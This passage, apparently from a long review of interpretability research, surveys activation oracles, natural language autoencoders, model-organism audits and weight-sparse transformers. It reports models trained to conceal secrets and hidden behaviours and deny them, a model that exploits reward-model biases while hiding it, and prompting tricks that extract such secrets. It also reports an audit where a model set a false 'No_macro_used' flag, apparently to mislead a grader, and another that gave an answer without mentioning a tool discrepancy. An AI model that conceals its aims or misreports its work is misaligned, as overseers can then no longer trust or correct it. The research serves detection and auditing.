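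As in Anthropic's example of an Irish user, described earlier, the target may also have represented only the clues, with the oracle drawing the conclusion from them. This case is the hardest to detect because the oracle does depend on the activation, so removing the activation would make the oracle fail whichever model drew the conclusion. A better test is whether the supposed belief affects the target's behavior, for instance by leading it to explain Irish tax rules when the user asks about tax, and whether intervening on the activation changes that behavior.

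### Comparing scores with and without activations

The other possibilities are easier to test. Suppose an oracle answers 60% of questions correctly with activations and 45% without them. Only 15 points can be credited to reading the activations. We would expect guessing to produce about 45 of every 60 correct answers, and we can't tell which are the other 15. Suppose also that an ordinary language model gets 57% by reading the original text. Text inversion could explain 12 of the 15 points, which leaves 3 as evidence that the oracle reports anything beyond the input.

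An oracle that always received activations in training may guess unusually badly without them, so its score without activations could make reading look more important than it is. Training a second explainer without activations gives a fairer measure of guessing. Compared with that baseline, activations added only about 4 points to the score of the Qwen patching explainer described earlier.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, compared explainers with ordinary models given the input text, using a benchmark from earlier explainer studies. The target model reads a text that mentions, say, the United States, and the explainer has to name the country's currency. Across six kinds of fact, an explainer for Llama-3.1-8B trained on LatentQA averaged 64%, as did an ordinary copy of Llama that received the text and the question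 but no activations. With Ministral, another 8-billion-parameter model, the explainer scored 61% and the ordinary copy 68%. A high score on this benchmark therefore shows only that the activations still contain the input text, or enough of it to answer the question.

To see whether text inversion could produce such scores, the team trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations. They then gave the imperfect reconstructions to an ordinary Llama, which again averaged 64%. Text inversion is enough to score well, but this doesn't prove that the trained explainers work that way.

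### Facts that only the target has learned

A better benchmark would ask about something that is in neither the text nor the explainer's training data. Li and colleagues created PersonaQA for this purpose. It describes 72 fictional people with six attributes each, such as their country and favourite sport. The researchers fine-tuned the target on about 500 synthetic biographies and interviews per person, then gave it the prompt "My name is" followed by one of the names. The explainer, which had not seen the biographies, received the activations and a question about the person.

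The dataset has three versions. In the plain version, the facts are what the names suggest, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the shuffled version, he comes from France and likes skiing. In the fantasy version, everything is invented, and Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and likes zephyrball. The table gives the average accuracy over the six attributes for Llama.

| Version | Text alone | Patchscopes (no training) | Explainer trained on LatentQA |
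|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Shuffled | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Fantasy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The trained explainer leads on the plain version, but its score falls sharply on the shuffled version, where the facts no longer suit the names. Given activations from a target that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones, so it was evidently guessing from the names rather than reading the activations. Patchscopes does better on the shuffled version partly because it produces an answer for each layer and gets credit if any of them is right, which helps when there are only a few common sports or board games to choose from.

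The zeros are harder to interpret because an explainer that was never trained on the word "Veloria" might be unable to produce it, whatever the activation contains. The target could recall most of the fantasy facts when prompted directly. Li and colleagues therefore trained the explainer on facts about a larger set of fantasy people before training it on LatentQA. On people it had not seen, it scored 15% to 33%, depending on the attribute, and a linear probe scored 18% to 38%. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so guessing among them would give about 10% or more.

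In the reverse test, the explainer had learned about the fantasy people, but the activations came from an ordinary Llama that had not. A faithful explainer should have scored zero, but this one scored between 12% and 45%. Lucky guesses may account for some of that, but none of the facts could have come from the target model.

These explainers had been trained only on LatentQA. Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of the shuffled test, with 100 people, to see whether oracles with more varied training would do better. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% with an untrained copy of the model to about 14% with the fully trained oracle. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Guessing should rarely succeed on this test, because the input contained only a name and many of the answers applied to just three to five of the 100 people. A score of 14% here is therefore better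 evidence that an oracle reads the activation than 64% on the currency benchmark.

It is unclear how high a perfect oracle could score. There were too few examples of each answer to train a linear probe for comparison, and Li and colleagues' probes averaged only 25% on their related dataset. The targets themselves answered more than 80% of open questions about the people correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, where chance is 50%. A target might retrieve Maria Silva's favourite food only when asked in the right form, in which case the activations for "My name is Maria Silva" would not contain it. Haiku's higher score may be due to how it learned the facts or how its oracle was trained.

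The oracles for Llama and Qwen did better on the yes-or-no questions than the fine-tuned targets. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the oracles may have access to information that the target can't easily use. If so, an oracle could correctly describe what an activation contains and still mislead people about what the target will do with it.

### Tests on ordinary models

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) applied Karvonen and colleagues' oracles to ordinary Qwen models instead of models with a planted secret. Nearly half of the oracle's answers about the model's reasoning were too generic to check (for example, that the model was "uncertain about its calculations"). More specific answers were often wrong. On a problem about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle reported that the model was missing the number of fish caught on the first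 day.

Three of the tests ruled out text inversion. In one, the target had to answer an arithmetic problem without written reasoning. The oracle had to predict the answer, but it kept giving the same few numbers, including 10 and 12, for problems whose answers ranged from −8,369 to 2,408.

In another experiment, researchers wrote 25 pairs of problems, one complete and one missing key information. For example, one version gave a swimming pool's length and width, and the other gave only its area. They found 54 neutral phrases in the target's reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", and inserted the same words into its reasoning about the incomplete problem, so the oracle received activations for identical words from two different contexts. The oracle reported missing information in 59% of cases when the problem was complete and 57% when it wasn't, and gave the same verdict in 53 of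 54 pairs. It never correctly identified what was missing. This suggests that the oracle was responding mainly to the words, although the activations for a few neutral words may not have contained the relevant information.

The remaining test was detecting sycophancy, which here means changing an answer to suit the user's stated preference. The researchers measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random sycophantic response gets a higher score than a random honest one. The oracle's best AUC was 0.60, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A probe reached 0.77, but they evaluated it on its own training data.

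Bauer and colleagues dispute this result. They found that oracles for Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything. On their sycophancy test, the original oracle's answers were right 50% of the time, but its AUC was 0.83 when they scored it by the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". However, Jakkli and colleagues had also reported an AUC, so the bias towards "No" explains the Jakkli result only if that AUC was calculated from the oracle's final answers. The oracle probably contains more information about sycophancy than is evident from its answers, but how much more is unsettled.

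The oracle did slightly better at explaining why a model backtracks, or stops in its reasoning to reconsider. Across 2,300 such points, about 10% of the oracle's answers were both specific and correct. After the researchers removed answers that another language model could have given from the preceding text alone, about 5% remained.

They then changed the reasoning before 15 of these points so that the model backtracked for a different reason, but kept the words at the point itself the same. In one case, the model had used an algebraic identity to check that 17 × 23 = 391, and they replaced this with a check of the last digit. The oracle's answer changed correctly in eight of the 15 cases, and in all eight it repeated a keyword from just before the point. The activations carried some information from the earlier context, but it may have been only the text itself.

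They also ran a control in which the oracle received no activations. Qwen often refuses to discuss topics censored in China or gives false answers about them, and they hoped an oracle would reveal the information Qwen withheld. They asked nine questions, three on each of three topics. The oracle detected censorship in five cases with activations and seven without them, while an ordinary Qwen that read the conversation detected it in five. The oracle started as a copy of Qwen, so it had learned the same facts, and a question about organ harvesting, for example, already names the subject. Its training also seems to have weakened the censorship it inherited. Nine questions are too few to show that activations made the answers worse, but the results give no sign that activations helped.

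One result is hard to explain unless the oracle reads the activations. The researchers added a "pirate" direction to the target's activations, so weak that another language model saw no change in the target's replies, yet the oracle described the target as thinking about the sea. Fine-tuning can also add a strong, consistent direction, which may make planted secrets easy to detect. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a workshop version of the study, recommends that every evaluation of an oracle include tasks that text inversion can't solve and a run without activations.

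### More specific answers and better measures of confidence

Bauer and colleagues designed their training questions, described earlier, to discourage both text inversion and guessing. They measured their overall gains on a set of tests they released as AObench. On these tests, the score for avoiding vague answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, where 0 is chance. Hallucination got worse at first, which they attribute to the oracle making more specific claims that could be wrong. Excluding that step, the score for avoiding hallucination rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. Language models judged many of the answers, and Bauer and colleagues warn that these judgements are noisy.

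Some of the earlier failures may also have come from giving the oracle too few activations. Jakkli and colleagues had supplied activations from only a few tokens at each point. On a backtracking test with Qwen3-8B, the original oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when it received only the last activation. With activations from the last 50 tokens, it averaged 2.10, more than an ordinary Qwen3-8B given the full text.

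Guessing would do less harm if an oracle's confidence showed when to trust it. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five measures of confidence for four oracles. A well-calibrated measure matches the oracle's actual accuracy, so answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The target models had been fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it, and the oracle received activations from the last ten tokens of a prompt that didn't contain the word. Without the activations, the oracle's input would be the same for all 20 possible words, so guessing would be right no more than 5% of the time on average. The oracles' free-text answers were right between 22% and 43% of the time, which is good evidence that they read something from the activations.

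An oracle's stated confidence was useless for judging whether its answer was right. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B gave 100% almost every time, and the one for Qwen3.6-27B reported higher confidence on average when it was wrong. For free-text answers, it was more reliable to ask the same question 20 times and count how often the most common answer came up. Bauer and colleagues similarly took ten samples and kept an answer only if at least eight agreed. Out of 1,000 answers, this would cut the wrong ones from 534 to about 11, but it would also cut the right ones from 466 to about 183.

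Another option is to give the oracle all 20 words and compare the probabilities it assigns to them. In Torrielli and colleagues' tests, this raised accuracy to between 53% and 65%, and at least 90% of the more confident half of the answers were right. But an auditor looking for an unknown objective can't list the possible answers in advance.

Calibration also measures how often an answer is right, so it can't show whether the answer came from the activations. The design of the secret-word task rules out most other sources. But on the currency benchmark, an oracle could be accurate, confident and perfectly calibrated while using the activations only to get the name of the country.

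### Information that an oracle leaves out

The list of candidate words also exposed the opposite problem, in which the oracle picked up information from the activation but left it out of its free-text answer. Most of the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words. The oracle wrote "secret" or "password" instead, often repeating a word from the question. When Torrielli and colleagues used the list on these cases, the oracle picked the right word between a third and half of the time.

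Training can make such omissions worse. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon". They then trained a separate oracle on the activations of each version. One might expect an oracle trained on the "leaf" model to be especially good at finding "leaf". In the clearest case, where the targets gave hints and their fine-tuning used no ordinary conversations, the results were the reverse:

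| Oracle trained on activations from | Named the exact word | Named the word or something close |
|---|---|---|
| The original Qwen | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| The model hiding this word | 35% | 51% |

The targets' replies sometimes contained clues, so an oracle may have solved some of these cases from recovered text. That doesn't explain why familiarity with a word made the oracle worse at naming it. When a target hid both "leaf" and "moon", oracles trained on "leaf" still gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, while oracles trained on "moon" did the opposite.

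A linear probe on the oracle's own late-layer activations could still identify the hidden word far more often than chance. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the oracle's fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23, the probability of the hidden word recovered more than when they removed it from other layers. The oracle had processed the information but failed to turn it into an answer. A plausible reason is that the hidden word influenced almost every activation in training but was hardly ever the answer to the training questions, so the oracle learned to treat it as background.

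If that explanation is right, training an oracle on a suspect model could cause the oracle to miss the trait the auditor is looking for, especially if the trait affects everything the model does. Training on the original model and then applying the oracle to fine-tuned versions, as Karvonen and colleagues did, avoids this risk, but the oracle could still miss a trait that the original model already had. The evidence comes from one base model and five words, and the differences were smaller for targets that refused to give hints.

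Bersia and Gaintseva's targets hid common English words, which an oracle can easily name. Some information may be much harder to put into words. Li and colleagues' explainer never produced a word like "Veloria" until they taught it the fantasy facts, and a model could represent a pattern that has no short name in any language. The descriptions from natural language autoencoders leave roughly 20 to 40% of the variance in activations unexplained. Some of that variance may be noise and some may be information the descriptions failed to express, but the reconstruction score doesn't show how much is each. An oracle's failure to mention a hidden aim is therefore weak evidence that the target has none. A linear probe can detect a pattern nobody has a word for, but only if someone already has labelled examples of it.

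## Comparisons of several methods on the same task

Researchers can't tell what an oracle has left out about an ordinary model, because they don't know what there was to find. They avoid this problem by using a model organism, a model trained to have a known hidden trait such as a secret word or a false belief. They can then ask users of each method what the model is hiding and count the right answers. This count lets them compare circuits, dictionaries and trained explainers, whose usual scores aren't comparable.

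The count measures whether someone using a method finds the planted fact, not whether the method correctly explains the mechanism. If one investigator traces the components that stop a model from saying "moon", and another gets the model to say it with a trick prompt, both have found the secret, but only the first has learned what prevents the model from saying it. A fair comparison therefore has to include both black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, and white-box methods, which use its activations or weights.

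### Secret words and hidden instructions

Karvonen and colleagues tested their activation oracles on three kinds of secret-keeping model that Cywiński and colleagues had built in 2025. In the first, the Taboo task, 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B each give hints about a secret word without saying it. In the second, Gemma answers as if it knows the user's gender but denies knowing it. In the third, Llama-3.3-70B receives an encoded instruction, called a side constraint, and follows it without revealing it. Karvonen and colleagues asked each model for its secret, which it didn't reveal, and gave the oracle the activations from that request.

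The oracle named the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On the side constraint, it scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best white-box method. Both of these white-box methods used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to activations from an earlier layer to see which tokens score highest. On gender, the oracle also beat the best white-box method, which used SAEs.

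Black-box prompting was harder for the oracle to beat. The best black-box method on all three tasks had the model continue a user message that began with words such as "The secret is". The oracle matched or beat this method on two of the three tasks. The model had learned to keep its secret when writing as the assistant, but it could still reveal the secret when writing as the user.

The oracle was also simpler to use than the earlier white-box methods, some of which needed up to four steps. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each task and kept the one that did better on separate validation prompts. They took the other methods' scores from the earlier study rather than rerunning the methods. The oracle had a large lead on Taboo but was still wrong roughly four times out of five. Giving it a single well-chosen activation instead of the whole sequence improved its score.

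In another test, an agent (a language model that uses tools over many steps) had to find out what six models had been fine-tuned on. The topics were risky financial advice, dangerous sports and bad medical advice. The oracle received the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations on an unrelated request for a joke, and the agent received the oracle's descriptions. The agent averaged 2 out of 5, the same as with an existing method for reading activation differences and slightly more than with black-box tools alone. A score of 2 means the agent identified the topic but not that the advice was bad. Most of the six models behaved normally on other topics, so a higher score may not have been possible. Unlike the oracle, the existing method had to be tuned for each model over about 100 trial runs.

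### A model trained to please reward models

Marks and colleagues created a more complicated target in 2025, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version based on Claude Haiku 3.5. This target exploits the biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Haiku first learned from documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. For example, they supposedly give higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught Haiku to act on 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

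An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model with different sets of tools. To succeed, it had to establish that Haiku knew about these biases as a documented phenomenon, so noticing chocolate in a recipe was not enough.

Earlier agents had succeeded with an SAE trained on the same documents as the target, but failed when the SAE's training data excluded those documents, so the successful SAE may have worked mainly as a way to search them. To avoid this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both their NLA and their SAE on general text. Agents with the NLA identified the cause even without access to the target's training data. A successful agent typically got Haiku to show one of its biases, then found descriptions such as "known reward model biases" in the NLA's output. The SAE did not reliably help agents, whichever combination of tools they had. It had features for individual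 biases, including chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

The NLA did not significantly increase the number of biases the agents found, and whether it helped them find the invented study depended on which data they could search. When agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the study, they often found it almost immediately by searching for "reward model", and the NLA gave no benefit. Agents with access to all the training data did worse because they mostly searched the later stages, and the NLA did help them.

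Some of the researchers' choices also favoured the NLA:

- **The rubric.** An earlier rubric gave too little credit to reports that relied on evidence from inside the model, so the researchers added a clause to credit it. They adjusted the rubric until the automated grader agreed with their own judgements of 22 reports, then froze it for all runs. The change is reasonable for this question, but it makes the results hard to compare with earlier ones.
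- **The starting point.** Like other NLAs, this one began as a copy of its target, so its weights already contained knowledge of the invented study. An auditor of a real model would do the same, but the verbaliser could have drawn on this knowledge instead of reading it from the activation. An NLA that started from an ordinary Haiku would help to separate the two.
- **The layer.** The researchers chose a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs for a layer two thirds of the way through, the usual depth for Anthropic's NLAs, mentioned specific biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

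### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

A contest with one target can't show whether a method works on others. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. Half were trained on example conversations and half on documents that described the behaviour. All were then trained not to admit to it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per run, and a run succeeded if any guess was right.

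With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best additional tools were all black-box. In each, another language model wrote varied prompts and the agent received the target's responses. Success rose to 58.0% when the target continued raw text, 53.2% when the target wrote the user's message, and 51.6% when the target continued an answer that someone else had begun. These techniques did not help when the agent wrote the prompts itself.

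White-box tools helped with only some models. On those that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, five white-box tools averaged a success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. Activation oracles were one of the two best tools, while SAEs and the logit lens helped little with any type of model. On models that had learned from conversations, the white-box tools did about as well as chat on average. Steering a model's activations towards honesty lowered overall success to 22.3%.

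The comparison was uneven, however, because the agent could give the prompt-writing tools hints about what to look for, while the oracle, the SAE and the logit lens used a fixed set of 50 general prompts. A secret loyalty may leave no trace in activations on prompts unrelated to politics.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found what they call a tool-to-agent gap, in which a tool produces useful evidence but the agent fails to benefit from it. The agent may rarely use the tool, fail to separate evidence from noise, or fail to turn the evidence into the right hypothesis. A low score can therefore result from the agent's weaknesses as much as the method's. This matters for scalability because plans for auditing large models usually rely on agents rather than human experts.

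### Predicting a model's decisions

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) gave every method the same inputs. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each model followed a random decision tree that used one to four of the facts. For example, a model might output yes if the car is red and was made after 2015.

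They also controlled how much a model would reveal about itself. Some models learned to explain their true rule, some learned no explanation, and others learned to give a false rule based on facts the true one didn't use. Without this control, a white-box tool might seem valuable on a model that would have explained itself when asked.

For each model, GPT-5.1 received ten of its decisions, in most cases with one tool's output on the same ten inputs, and wrote a rule for predicting the rest. GPT-4.1 then applied the rule to the other 90 inputs. The table shows the percentage of decisions GPT-4.1 predicted correctly, averaged over 240 models per column. The 90% confidence intervals are about ±2 percentage points.

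| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE features chosen by gradient | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
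| None, with a search over decision trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Asking the models worked best when they explained their true rule. Otherwise, only the two gradient-based methods gave consistent gains, of roughly 3 to 5 points. Relevance patching, the better of the two, is a variant of attribution patching that changes how the gradient passes back through the model. Neither method needs a trained dictionary or explainer, so both are among the white-box methods that take the least compute.

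The last row shows how small the gain was. This method used no language model and nothing from inside the target. It searched for decision trees that fitted the ten decisions and took their majority vote. With false explanations, it came within 0.2 points of relevance patching. However, it relied on the fact that the rule was a decision tree, which nobody would know about an ordinary model.

Gradients were more useful for finding the relevant facts than for finding the exact rule. Relevance patching without explanations scored 78.4% on a combined measure of precision and recall for the facts in the predicted rule, compared with 61.6% for the ten decisions alone. An agent that knows the year matters, for example, must still work out whether the cut-off is 2010 or 2015.

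Because Zhong and colleagues knew every rule, they could also examine why the other tools failed. They used each tool's output to score each fact, then measured what the scores depended on. Whether the fact was part of the rule accounted for 56% of the variance in relevance-patching scores, but no more than about 2% for the logit lens and SAE methods. Almost half the variance in logit-lens scores depended on which fact was being scored. The logit lens reflected the content of the model's input rather than how the model used it, so it might highlight a car's colour in every model, whether or not colour affected the decision.

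These results don't show that the weaker methods would fail in other settings. The SAEs and transcoders were trained on the original Gemma, so they may have missed changes from fine-tuning. Each fact also corresponded to particular words in the prompt, which makes gradients easy to interpret. A hidden aim might not correspond to any particular words. Pando didn't include activation oracles or NLAs.

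### How the training method changes the winner

Model organisms are useful only if their traits are about as hard to find as those of ordinary models, but fine-tuning can make planted traits too easy to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give each of 61 small models one of three harmless quirks, such as false beliefs about baking cakes. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

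Even so, the methods' success varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the model. The ranking of training methods also changed from one quirk to another and sometimes between model families. Oracles seldom succeeded when the researchers had added the quirk to the data for a model's original preference training, which is closer to how an unwanted trait might arise. The researchers also trained new models on the replies of existing model organisms. An investigator using oracles identified the quirk in 16.3% of cases for these new models, compared with 41.1% for the originals. Most of the strongest results required comparing the model with its version from before fine-tuning, and there may be no such version for a trait that a company's model picked up in ordinary training.

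Training can also make a method look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that the Pando models had lost some general abilities, probably because they had learned to give one-word answers, and that their chat quality was 86% of the original Gemma's. The researchers retrained 80 of the models with the same rules but a gentler method. The logit lens improved most on the models that recovered the most general ability. This is only a correlation, and it doesn't show that the logit lens would beat the black-box baseline on healthier models.

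The two studies complicate the idea of a realistic model organism. Szablewski and colleagues found that more realistic training often made quirks harder to find, while Wang and colleagues found that the logit lens worked better on models that stayed closer to the original. A method that leads on one set of models, as the oracle does on Taboo with 21% against 4%, may therefore not lead on another.

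### Probes, SAEs and the pragmatic programme

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared SAEs with linear probes on the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Linear probes on the raw activations did better than probes that used SAE features, particularly on kinds of prompts absent from the training data. The team then made SAE research a lower priority. An SAE may have no single feature for harmful intent. But probes need labelled examples, so researchers can't train one to detect a problem that nobody has thought of.

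Neel Nanda, who leads the team, has since argued for a pragmatic approach to interpretability, in which researchers choose tasks that matter for safety, compare their methods with simple alternatives such as prompting, and judge progress by the results. He once thought interpretability was a realistic way to make highly reliable safeguards for powerful AI, but now doubts that any current approach can provide them. One reason is that even an explanation of 99% of a model can't rule out deception in the other 1%.

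An unreliable method can still be useful when combined with others. Suppose reading a model's written reasoning misses 20% of dangerous cases and a probe misses 50%. If their errors are independent, the two together miss 10%. Nanda suggests using probes as a first filter that passes suspicious cases to slower checks. He also expects interpretability to help explain strange behaviour by suggesting hypotheses that researchers can test in other ways.

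Critics reply that a method can succeed on a task, such as improving a safety score, without teaching anyone how the model works, and that a real discovery about the model may not improve any score. They argue that interpretability researchers also have to do the extra work of using a model's internals, which competing methods don't require. If only scores count, only research that beats prompting will survive, even if other work would have led to more understanding. They cite NLAs as one example, because NLAs confabulate and don't reveal which part of an activation led to a claim.

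The contests partly support both sides. They exposed weaknesses in SAEs and the logit lens that had not been obvious from reconstruction scores and plausible examples. Pando also produced some understanding, because the researchers knew the true rules and could check what each tool responded to. But the best tools in AuditBench find a hidden behaviour without explaining it. That may be enough for an auditor who needs to know whether a model is secretly loyal to a country, but not for predicting whether further training will remove the loyalty or only teach the model to hide it better.

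### Audits of models before release

Anthropic's 2026 audits of two models used several of these methods, mostly to investigate particular behaviours. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 used NLAs, attribution graphs and steering. The auditors steered the model to make it less likely to recognise a test, and ran nine safety evaluations with different amounts of steering. They used NLAs to investigate the model's replies in unexpected languages and to find out why it sometimes ignored its tools' results.

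In one such case, a user asked Opus to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The auditors had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out the answer before calling the tool and later relied on its own result. They also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Opus gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the mismatch rather than planned to deceive. An attribution graph also suggested that Opus had computed the answer early and relied on it. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while Opus read the problem, and they influenced the answer more than a feature for the tool's 492 did.

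The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on that model, describes a case from training. The model had to complete a task without using macros, but it used one and added a line to its script that set "No_macro_used" to true. The NLA's descriptions presented this line as a way to mislead a grader, although the model had written nothing about a grader or misleading one. The script shows that the line was false, but the motive is harder to confirm. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to use NLAs in future audits to check whether models recognise tests without saying so.

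## Training models that are easier to explain

The methods described so far take the target model as given. Researchers can instead train a model that is easier to explain, but such a model is harder to train or less capable. Several projects have tried this with language models. For example, a team at OpenAI forced most of a model's weights to be zero, and the start-up Guide Labs built models that express their predictions in terms of labelled concepts.

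### Forcing most weights to zero

A neuron in an ordinary transformer can read from and write to every entry of the residual stream, so training can spread one concept over many neurons and mix it with other concepts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this by training models in which each neuron has only a few connections.

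The team trained small GPT-2-style transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the weights largest in magnitude in each matrix and set the rest to zero. For example, if a matrix has weights 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.7 and is limited to two nonzero weights, only 0.9 and −0.7 remain. A zeroed weight can return if a later update makes it large enough. At the start of training, all weights can be nonzero. The limit then tightens gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

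### Extracting a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two completions, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. To extract a circuit, they used an optimiser to search for the smallest set of nodes that kept the task loss at 0.15, equivalent to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a component reads or writes one entry of the residual stream, so it is much smaller than the attention heads in the GPT-2 circuit for names. They froze each node outside the set at its average value over the pretraining data.

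At equal pretraining loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than the dense model's. Removing only a circuit's nodes from the full model severely damaged its performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The first multilayer perceptron turns the opening quotation mark into two values. One is positive for any quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first value to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where that value determines the answer.

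Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. This explanation predicts that the model will fail on long nested lists, because the extra tokens lower the average. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. The full sparse model did fail on such lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's size, because the explanation predicted something new about the whole model.

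The researchers interpreted three circuits by hand, each in about a day of work, but they had chosen tasks whose circuits looked simple. In more complex circuits, many nodes still had several functions.

### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits would not fully pass causal scrubbing. In early experiments, they had much more trouble finding circuits that still worked when the nodes outside the circuit took random values from real inputs instead of their average values.

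*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work with models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models had clearly smaller circuits on two of three tasks. But the pruning method also found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the right word after a phrase about a named person was "is" for men and "when" for women, instead of "he" and "she". This circuit reached more than 95% accuracy with about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real pronouns. Training would not have rewarded the nonsense rule, so pruning had probably built the behaviour out of nodes that normally do other things.

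In another of Drori's tasks, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. The two people had opposite genders in every prompt Drori used for pruning, so a circuit could also succeed by picking the pronoun that didn't match the second person. When both people had the same gender, the full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it doesn't rely on this shortcut. Many of the pruned circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability in those cases.

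Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. Part of the problem may be that Drori switched nodes off by setting them to zero. This usually gave smaller circuits than setting nodes to their average values, but Drori later suspected that it also made the circuits less faithful. Choosing a method because it finds smaller circuits can therefore produce worse explanations.

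In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided pruning by testing one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, found where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters, such as "after an opening quotation mark". A rule passes if restoring the weight only where the rule applies recovers at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply recovers at most 25%. The rule must also apply to no more than half of the text.

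Of the nonzero weights sampled from OpenAI's sparse model, 15% had a rule that reliably passed on new text. Drori's models allow a closer comparison because the sparse and dense versions have the same architecture. The figures were 9.6% for the sparse version and 1.5% for the dense one. Sparse training seems to make individual weights easier to interpret, but most of the nonzero weights still have no short rule that passes. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

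### Model size, compute and existing models

In a model of fixed size, fewer nonzero weights mean smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off. When Gao and colleagues made the model wider but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, its predictions improved and its circuits shrank. Each neuron had fewer connections, drawn from a larger set of possible ones. Training on more text, by contrast, improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

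The researchers could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still calls this a challenge. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because of hardware. An H100 GPU can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on dense blocks of numbers, but scattered weights suit its more flexible units, which can perform only about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues expect better software to narrow the gap but think that sparse models can never match the efficiency of dense ones.

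Sparse models might still help to explain dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between it and an existing dense model at every layer. They trained both to preserve the dense model's original prediction when a run starts in one model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the other.

The researchers tried this with a pair of four-layer models. They gave the sparse model a double-quoted string, changed the value that represents the type of quotation mark, and used a bridge to carry the change over to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar change that should have made the dense model expect a colon after "return True" had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the bridges can be used to find directions in the dense model that affect its answers,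 but don't show that the dense model uses the same circuit as the sparse one.

Retraining may also be less necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with the neurons of ordinary multilayer perceptrons as with SAE features, and they used those neurons to trace circuits. Sparse circuits are easier to read, although each neuron in them may still have several meanings.

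### Gao's case for full understanding

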